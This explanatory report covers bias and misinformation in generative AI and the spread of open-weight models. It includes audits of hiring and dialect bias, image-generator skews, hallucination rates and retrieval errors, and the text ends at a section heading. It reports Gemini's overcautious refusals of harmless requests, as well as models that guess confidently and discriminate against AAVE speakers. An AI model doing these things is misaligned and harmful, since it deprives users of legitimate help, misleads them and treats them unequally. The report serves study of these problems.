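# Bias and misinformation from generative AI, and the accidental and deliberate harms of open-source models

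## What do bias, misinformation and open release mean for generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a very large collection of existing material. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image generators such as Midjourney are another kind. Each is built around a program called a generative model. People use these models to draft letters, sort job applications, look up symptoms and illustrate the news, so it matters whether a model treats people evenly and whether its statements are true.

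Who holds the model also matters. Some companies keep it on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can copy it, change it and run it where the company can't monitor it. If the model turns out to be biased, unreliable or useful to forgers, nobody can recall the copies.

### How a developer makes a model

A generative model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does with any input. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, which are set by training rather than by hand.

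The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides the development of a model into stages. The developer first collects data, much of it from the internet, and cleans it by deleting duplicates and filtering out some harmful material. Pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

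In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. The training program feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). If the model gave the actual next word a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the program moves on to the next passage. After billions or trillions of examples, the model is very good at continuing text.

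A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and the rest to other words. If the software picks in proportion to those probabilities, about one answer in seven will be "Sydney". The probabilities reflect how such sentences tend to continue in the training data, and no step in the process checks whether the sentence is true. The likely continuation is usually true, because people mostly write that the capital is Canberra. Where people often write something false, or have written almost nothing, the likely continuation may be false. Image generators mostly learn to remove random noise from a picture step by step, guided by a caption, but they also produce a probable result for the words they are given.

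Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. The developer shows it examples of good answers, or has people rate its answers and rewards the kind they prefer. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage. For mathematics and programming, the developer can reward answers that a computer has confirmed as correct, so training can reward truth directly, but only where a machine can check it. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. The product may include a web search, which gives the model fresh documents to work from, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters run on the company's computers, whereas the refusals learned in training are part of the model's weights.

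Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. This costs far less than the first training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while some researchers have fine-tuned very capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune a model.

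### Unequal portrayal and unequal decisions

Bias can mean any sort of slant in everyday speech. In a generative model it means a systematic difference in how the model portrays or judges people, one that follows their group and not the relevant facts. "Systematic" is the important word, because a single odd answer proves little when the software picks its words partly by chance. (Engineers also use "bias" for one type of number inside a neural network. It has nothing to do with prejudice.)

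Training could produce such a difference. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that associates occupations with a gender because the society that produced its training data did so. A model that predicts well will reproduce the patterns in its data, including those its developer didn't want it to learn.

Smith and colleagues sort harms with an existing taxonomy that separates representational harm from allocative harm. Representational harm concerns how people are portrayed. An image generator that draws a man nearly every time someone asks for a surgeon repeats a stereotype, though no particular woman loses a job because of the picture. Allocative harm occurs when opportunities or resources are distributed unfairly. If an employer uses a model to rank applications and it marks down equally qualified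 women, some of them miss an interview. Evidence of one harm is weak evidence of the other, since a model could draw stereotyped surgeons and still rank surgeons' applications fairly, or the reverse. The taxonomy also covers services that work worse for some people than for others, such as a system that fails to understand the way many African Americans speak.

All of this treats bias as a measurable gap, and Smith and colleagues object to stopping there. They reviewed 91 empirical papers on generative AI and Black communities, along with 28 articles, opinion pieces and reports written for the public. The research concentrated on detecting bias by technical means and traced its causes no further than the dataset, while the public writing traced them back to history and institutions. One worry in that writing was that a developer might "correct" a model for bias by censoring parts of Black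 history, which a test that only compares scores between groups could miss. Researchers still need the measurable definition to compare models, but it does not cover everything people mean when they call a model biased.

### False information, by mistake and on purpose

Writers on false information long used their main terms loosely, but most academics now agree on what they mean. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) give the agreed definitions in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, an October report by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster. Misinformation is information that is false or misleading according to the best public evidence at the time, created and spread by people who don't know it is false. Disinformation is created and spread by people who know it is false or misleading, and who mostly want some political or social effect. Scams,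 hoaxes and clickbait also mislead people on purpose, but for money or amusement, and academics tend to list them separately.

These definitions depend on what people know, so the same chatbot error can be misinformation or disinformation. A chatbot that invents a court case (an error usually called a "hallucination") has no intent to deceive. If a user believes the answer and posts it, the post is misinformation. If someone else recognises the mistake but keeps sharing it because it suits a campaign, it becomes disinformation.

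It is also not always clear whether AI was involved. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues collected 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 and that mentioned a possible role for AI. The fact-checkers were certain AI was involved in 33 of them and almost certain in another 13. The rest used weaker words or did not assess the likelihood directly. The collection contains many deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, sound or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. It also includes images of events that really happened, such as a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro being led from a plane. The researchers class that picture as only "narrowly inaccurate", along with 17 of the other items.

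The same report describes apparently deliberate harm. The most frequent target it found was Keir Starmer, prime minister during the study period. Faked videos showed him announcing charges for toilets, a tax on Christmas decorations and a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. The videos followed a nearly identical template, which suggests either an organised operation or people copying one another. Who was responsible for them could not be identified from the data.

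Generative AI can spread misinformation by accident. After an attack on a train at Huntingdon in 2025, fake images of it circulated, and the chatbot Grok and the AI summaries in Google Lens wrongly identified them as images of the real event. Whoever made the images may have meant to mislead people, but there is no sign that anyone at either company intended its product to present them as real.

Accidental and deliberate harms differ in intent, which is not a measure of how much damage they do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, dividing the risks of published models into misuse and accidents. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models.

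### From closed service to open source

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. The table follows the steps that Bengio and colleagues describe, with their examples.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read about the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Type requests and receive answers | Midjourney v7 |
| Access for other software | Build products that send requests to the developer's computers | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
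| Access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model, still on the developer's computers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Download, run, study and alter the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, training data and code | Also examine how the developer made the model, and try to rebuild it; some licences limit use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The big change comes at the fifth row. In the rows above it, every request passes through a computer that the developer or a licensed host controls, so the company can watch for abuse, fix a fault for everyone at once or close an account. From the fifth row down, the company can do none of this for copies that other people run.

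Newspapers and companies call most models in the fifth row "open source", but strictly they are open-weight. The term "open source" comes from ordinary software, where a programmer who has the source code has everything needed to understand and change the program. Weights are a poor equivalent because they are the result of training, and a reader cannot tell from a trillion numbers what went into them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore asks for more in its *Open Source AI Definition*. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release every document, since some data cannot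 lawfully be shared, but must describe all the data and say where to get whatever is obtainable.

Few leading developers do this. Many treat their data and training methods as trade secrets, and some also attach conditions to the weights. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. Models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, by which time downloads of merely open-weight models had overtaken those of truly open-source ones for the first time. With the weights alone, outsiders can test a model for unequal treatment and try to train the bias away, but they cannot trace it to the documents it came from.

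### Open models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. The leader at the start of December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on November 4. Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish open models. Outside China, the French company Mistral offers Mistral Large 4, and on December 1 Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model so far.

Giving away such an expensive product can make commercial sense. When Moonshot unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can reach many more users than Moonshot's computers could serve.

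Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail the best closed ones. He takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and counts back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Ergo was 177. The true gap could be greater, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. His figures also show no steady narrowing of the gap at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and the two Kimi models were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026.

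How open and closed models compare depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Amazon (2026) reports 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. Amazon also ran programming tasks from its own business, whose data it had kept out of training. On these, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. On Amazon's longest tasks, the best closed model scored 72.6% and no open model exceeded 20.5%. Amazon was testing its own product and is not a neutral judge, but its results put closed competitors ahead. Public tests probably understate the gap between open and closed models on long, unfamiliar work. These programming tests don't measure whether a model is fair or truthful.

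Few people could run the leading open models at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi in the three-trillion class. Models of that size need a rack of costly hardware and skilled operators. The public often downloads far smaller models. Among models posted to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranked second. The top ten also included two language models with one billion weights or fewer, small enough to run on a phone.

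## How does a generative model become biased, and how large is the bias now?

Bias can enter a model at every stage of development, from collecting text to post-training. Few companies disclose how they train their models, so most of what researchers know about the causes comes from open data and open models. Measuring the bias is easier, because anyone who can send requests to a model can test it. In the best-known test, which changes only the name on a résumé, older models favored white and male applicants. Newer models have lost or even reversed that preference, but tests that use less obvious cues still find large gaps.

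### Where bias comes in

Researchers have traced dialect through more of the process than any other cue. African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which some linguists call African American Language, is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For instance, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Many African Americans and some other people use AAVE.

Pretraining data contains very little African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text with an automatic classifier, which labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general-purpose collections as AAVE. These figures are probably too high. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out.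 Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Some of the shortage comes from filtering. Developers remove web pages that look like junk or abuse, and C4's developers removed any page containing a word from a list of banned terms. Deas and colleagues found that this list removed about 37% of the documents classed as AAVE but only about 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automatic filters on text from another collection, and 13 were more likely to remove AAVE than mainstream white English. The remaining text is a poor sample of how people really speak. Of the C4 texts that did contain features of the dialect, the native speakers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from company social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things.

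Models are worse at learning what rarely appears in their training data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine open base models the same problems in AAVE and in standard American English and measured the pretraining loss, −log p, where p is the probability a model gives the actual next token. The loss was about 0.56 higher per token for AAVE, so the models typically gave the actual next token a little over half the probability they gave in standard English (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57).

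One possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. It may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three. Yang fed the models both versions letter by letter, which removes that difference. The gap in correct answers narrowed in four models and widened in five, so the tokenizer can't be the main cause when a model is in use. The rest of the gap must come from the weights. Yang trained no models, however, so could not show at which stage the weights acquired it.

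Post-training can also add bias. People can't rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers use the ratings they do have to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. If the raters favour standard English, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the model being trained. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models for this problem. They were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting preferences for AAVE texts, according to a summary in Haq and Saldías's *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Yang found a less regular pattern in ten reward models. They tended to score a correct answer lower when the question was an AAVE version of an algorithm problem, but higher when it was an AAVE version of a logic or planning problem, and the differences were small.

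Post-training can also remove bias, but only if someone has looked for it. A company that compares how its model treats Black and white names can keep training until it treats them the same. That training may not change how the model treats dialect speakers or 55-year-old women. Outsiders can't observe the process, so they can only compare what has improved with what hasn't.

### Changing only the name

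A paired audit gives a model two inputs that are identical except for one cue. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious résumés under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied it to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They built four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

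The researchers showed the model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. They set the software to always choose the most probable answer, to minimize randomness.

Only pairs in which the model accepts one applicant and rejects the other contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 510 of the 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

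Could chance have produced it? If the race suggested by the name made no difference, each split decision would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 of them would fall about 698 to each side. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 only one time in 20, so 186 effectively rules it out. (The four pairs built for each advertisement are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues allowed for that in a second analysis and reached the same conclusion.)

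Because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, the 2.12-point gap means that it rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones. The gap was also larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

None of the 13 models released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The figures for six of the 14 models show the range.

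| Model | Release | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points (+ favours white names) | Pairs with split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
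| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

Bias by sex changed in the same way. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

GPT-5.4-mini had practically no average racial gap, but changing the name still changed its decision in 7.4% of pairs (last column of the table), more often than with GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes went both ways and cancelled out in the average. Some may have come from the particular names or from small numerical differences between runs, rather than from race. Still, equal averages don't rule out that a name affected the decision on an individual applicant.

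Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training produced the reversal. That is plausible, since the reversal appears in models from eight developers that presumably all wanted to avoid the same scandal. However, the comparison includes only one older model, and many of the newer ones are the smaller, cheaper members of their families.

### The same test with a dialect

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked a broader set of questions. He gave 19 models short self-introductions that differed only in the writer's first name, and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the writer, such as whether they were hireable, intelligent or lazy. The paper's two experiments produced over 4 million judgments. The introductions gave the models almost no basis for answering. After the name, one reads, "I enjoy quiet moments at home.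 Routine suits me fine."

The models mostly favored minority names on hireability. All 19 rated people with Arab names hireable more often than those with white names, by 7.6 percentage points on average, and all 19 also favored Black names, by 3.1 points. Asian names had an advantage in 17 models, while Hispanic names had no consistent advantage. But the models were less likely to describe people in any of the four groups as self-disciplined than those with white names, and the gap was largest for Black names, at 6.0 points.

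Most of these name effects are small. Only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction, and none of the 19 hireability gaps for Black names was significant on its own. The evidence for bias is that so many models show gaps in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent experiments would provide, because the models learned from overlapping data and all received the same texts.

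Törnberg then tested dialect instead of names. When he rewrote 15 introductions in AAVE without changing their content, hireability fell in all 19 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of them individually. The average fall was 30.5 points, about ten times the size of the advantage from Black names.

The models were also far less likely to call the AAVE texts professional in tone. One could defend that answer as a report of workplace convention, since many employers treat the dialect as informal. Some of the other answers are much harder to defend. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to a question about prison for 22% of the AAVE introductions and none of the standard ones. For drug use, the figures were 26.9% and 0.4%.

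Törnberg argues that models favour Black names but mark down a Black dialect because developers correct the biases that auditors can easily see. Anyone comparing two texts that are identical except for the name will notice if "Lakisha" scores below "Emily". Dialect is a less obvious signal, and fewer people test for it. This explanation fits the names experiment, where minority names clearly gained only on the question that researchers audit most often. However, Törnberg inferred it from the models' answers and could not see how the companies trained them.

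Earlier work supports this. Haq and Saldías describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models spoke well of African Americans when a prompt named the race, but linked AAVE with negative traits when it did not. In their own experiment, Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man, but almost never refused when the request was in AAVE and didn't mention race.

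Stating an identity prompted caution that writing in dialect did not. Answers to the dialect request had more negative content but were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, so it is hard to describe them as simply worse treatment. The whole AAVE condition used one invented sentence, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help", so some of the effect may come from that sentence rather than the dialect.

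*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) fits the explanation less well. The study paired 2,019 real tweets in AAVE with versions in standard English. Three models rated them for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and generally rated the AAVE versions less favourably. The gap grew when a model was given both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference rose by about 52%.

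The researchers also told the models which tweet was in AAVE. In the side-by-side test, this widened the gap in two of the three models, though it should have narrowed the gap if a visible label were enough to trigger a correction. Perhaps developers had trained their models to be careful about the names of races but not the names of dialects. Törnberg's explanation could then still hold, but only in a narrower form in which models correct for the particular cues that developers test, not for every visible cue.

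Kondapally and colleagues' finding also suggests that Törnberg's 30.5-point gap might have been smaller if the models had received each text alone. He gave them the dialect texts in mixed batches of ten, so a batch would usually have contained both dialects.

Dialect can also affect whether a model answers correctly, even when the model isn't judging the speaker. A résumé audit would not detect this effect. Yang found that nine small models were about 3 points less accurate on mathematics, logic and similar problems when the question was in AAVE. Random typing errors and translation into other languages reduced accuracy less. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5, also did worse in AAVE.

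### Age and sex together

Age stereotypes are unusually easy to check because the census records people's ages. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) collected nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women consistently looked younger than men in this material, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. On the film database IMDb, where the researchers could check real ages, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male celebrities. AI developers train models on this kind of material.

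The researchers then had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The résumés for women described people who were 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the résumés out of 100, older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women.

That extra benefit for men was only about 0.04 of a point per year of age, or less than one point over 20 years. Young women also scored higher than young men, so the scores favour older men rather than men in general.

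These results came from GPT-4o mini, in tests that the article dates to June 2024. Gao and colleagues date the model's release to July 2024, so one of these details must be slightly wrong. The model is about two and a half years old, and current models may produce different figures.

Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, and in their audit it favoured women by 1.85 points. The two findings are compatible, because Gao and colleagues supplied finished résumés while Guilbeault and colleagues let the model invent them. The same model could give a woman a slight advantage over a man with identical qualifications and still give her fewer qualifications when asked to write her résumé. In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault criticises companies for relying on filters that block material flagged as stereotypical. Such filters would miss a résumé that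 makes a woman slightly too young, because nothing in the text is recognisably stereotypical.

The article also reports an experiment with 459 people, which did not involve generative AI. Some participants searched Google Images for pictures of people in various occupations, uploaded one and estimated the average age in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same job. Compared with the estimates of a control group that had searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after a man's.

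Participants chose their own pictures, so part of the 5.46 years may reflect what they already believed. The comparison with the control group is better evidence that pictures can shift beliefs, at least for a few minutes. The experiment did not test generated pictures, though they could plausibly have the same effect.

### Who appears in a generated picture

The usual test for bias in image generators is to ask for a person in some occupation and count who appears. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open models, to make 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. Women's share of the US workforce averages about half across those occupations, but 76.4% of the people in the images were men.

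Bias did not fall steadily with newer versions. The share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of American scientists but no more than 18% of the scientists in any version's images. They are 92% of hair stylists but only 31% of those in SDXL's images. The models evidently did not reproduce the makeup of the workforce, though they may have reproduced that of the pictures in their training data.

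All four versions are old for image models, but open models can remain in use long after release. Longpre and colleagues' download figures show that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still popular in 2025. Gupta and Brown also tested a closed OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, on five occupations. Of the programmers it generated, 80% were male, compared with 97% to 100% for Stable Diffusion. The test used only 20 images per occupation, so it is only weak evidence that the closed model is less skewed.

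Newer closed models also show strong gender skews. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, requested 3,200 photorealistic images of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. The OpenAI model's results depended heavily on the wording. It produced a man in 99.2% of the images for "a human being" but in only 27.5% of those for "someone". These prompts name no job, so the results can't be compared with workforce statistics, but 93.7% is far above women's share of the world population, which is about half.

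Both image studies used a program called DeepFace to classify the faces, and relying on it is less of a problem for sex than for race. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the program on 48. An error rate that low could not turn an even split into 76.4%. Balestri's figure for race, that 96.4% of the people were white, is less reliable. He also measured skin tone, and for the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's images fell into the two middle types of a six-step scale, so the faces labelled white varied considerably in skin tone. The two darkest types hardly appeared in either model's images, so the finding that dark-skinned people are largely missing does not depend on DeepFace's racial labels.

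Written descriptions can err in the opposite direction on race. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Compared with official statistics, the profiles underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Some of the white shortfall arises because the official figures can count one person as both white and Hispanic, while the models usually assigned a single label. This difference in counting can't explain the shortage of Black workers, or why the models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic.

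Van der Linden and colleagues also found that the models tended to assign a single sex to each occupation. One would expect this from a system that strongly favours the most probable answer. If 70% of the people in a job are women, "woman" is the best guess for any one of them, but a model that makes the best guess every time will produce a workforce with no men. A model can thus exaggerate a real difference even if its training data are accurate.

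Developers who try to counter such patterns can overcorrect. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Users had been sharing historically inaccurate images, including some of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It had also made the model too cautious, and the model refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August.

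The tuning was sensibly meant to keep the model from producing a white man every time someone asks for a picture of a doctor. But the same variety misrepresents history in a picture of the German army in 1943, and a general push towards diversity affects both requests. Balestri suggests that Gemini's current tendency to favour women may be another overcorrection, though he could not see how Google trained the model. If so, the overcorrection applies to gender but not to skin colour, because the same images contain almost no dark-skinned people.

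The reversed gaps in hiring raise the same problem in a milder form. Gao and colleagues regard a preference for Black names as no more acceptable than a preference for white ones, since both violate equal treatment. Others may accept some preference as a remedy for past discrimination, but there is no sign that the employers using these models chose that preference.

### From an audit to a real decision

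A recruiter with 300 applications usually wants a shortlist, which requires comparing applicants rather than judging each one separately. Kondapally and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model to compare texts can enlarge a bias that looks modest when it sees each text alone.

The cut-off also affects the gap. The models in Gao and colleagues' audit accepted anywhere from 13% to 91% of applicants, and a gap measured at one acceptance rate is weak evidence of the gap at another. The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's newest models to get one-word answers, but an employer might leave it on. Any of these differences could make the real gap larger or smaller than the audited one.

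Few people write a résumé in AAVE, so the drop in hireability that Törnberg found would seldom arise in résumé screening. It could matter more where software processes people's own speech or casual writing, such as the transcript of a video interview or a chat with a recruiting bot. He also constructed his AAVE texts himself from a list of grammatical features. Kondapally and colleagues' findings from real tweets support the direction of his result, but not its size.

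Nearly all of this evidence is American, including the name records, the dialect and the workforce statistics. Kondapally and colleagues cite one study that found similar prejudice against German dialects, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the United States. But that study doesn't show how a model treats a Turkish name in Berlin or a low-caste surname in Delhi.

Evidence about products in use is missing. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge did not decide whether the claims are true, and none of the audits can show whether they are, because Workday's product is not a chatbot with a short prompt. Testing the claims would require records of who applied, how the software rated them and whom the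 employers then interviewed.

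## How often do chatbots state falsehoods, and why?

Anyone with a reliable source can check a single statement, whereas bias usually shows only across many answers. Researchers and journalists have checked many chatbot statements, but the failure rates they report vary widely, mainly because they use different questions and count different things as failures.

Most of the errors occur because the model guesses when it lacks the information to answer, relies on an unsuitable web page, or accepts a false premise in the question.

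### Guessing

Because a language model writes likely continuations of a text, it can answer a question even when it has never learned the relevant fact. If someone asks what year a minor railway bridge opened, and the date hardly appeared in the training data, the model spreads probability over dozens of plausible years. It still picks one, and the answer sounds as confident as a correct one would. The model could also answer "I don't know", but only if training has made those words likely enough.

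Training often makes chatbots unlikely to admit ignorance. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p points on average and an admission earns 0, so guessing never lowers the average score. Kalai and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, made this argument in 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, quotes their statement that models are "optimized to be good test-takers" in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). If a wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only when p was above one half.

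The testing firm Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers in this way on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in law, health, business, software and other fields. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed on them. People often misread it as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore missed 46 and gave a wrong answer to about 40 of those, so it was wrong on about 40% of all the questions.

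Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. In late October 2026, the firm reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

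A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12%. That is more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly, but a user could still get fewer false answers from it than from a model that guesses less often and gets far fewer questions right.

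Models have improved quickly by this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its models' hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

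### Relying on the wrong page

Most chatbots can now search the web. The software turns the user's question into one or more searches, fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on the question and the pages. Searching can supply facts that the model never learned, such as yesterday's election result, but it can also introduce errors, because the model may treat an unreliable page as reliable.

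The EBU's study contains many examples from mid-2025. When asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot mentioned a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lewd jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as reporting.

Chatbots can also state falsehoods after retrieving an accurate page. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and said in the same answer that he had died on April 21. Years of training data had made the first claim likely, and the model produced it despite having the correct information.

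Retrieval works best when someone has already published a correction. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole difference. Still, a new rumour is hardest to handle in its first hours, when the only pages about it may be the ones spreading it. Some propagandists publish pages hoping chatbots will find them.

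### Accepting a false premise

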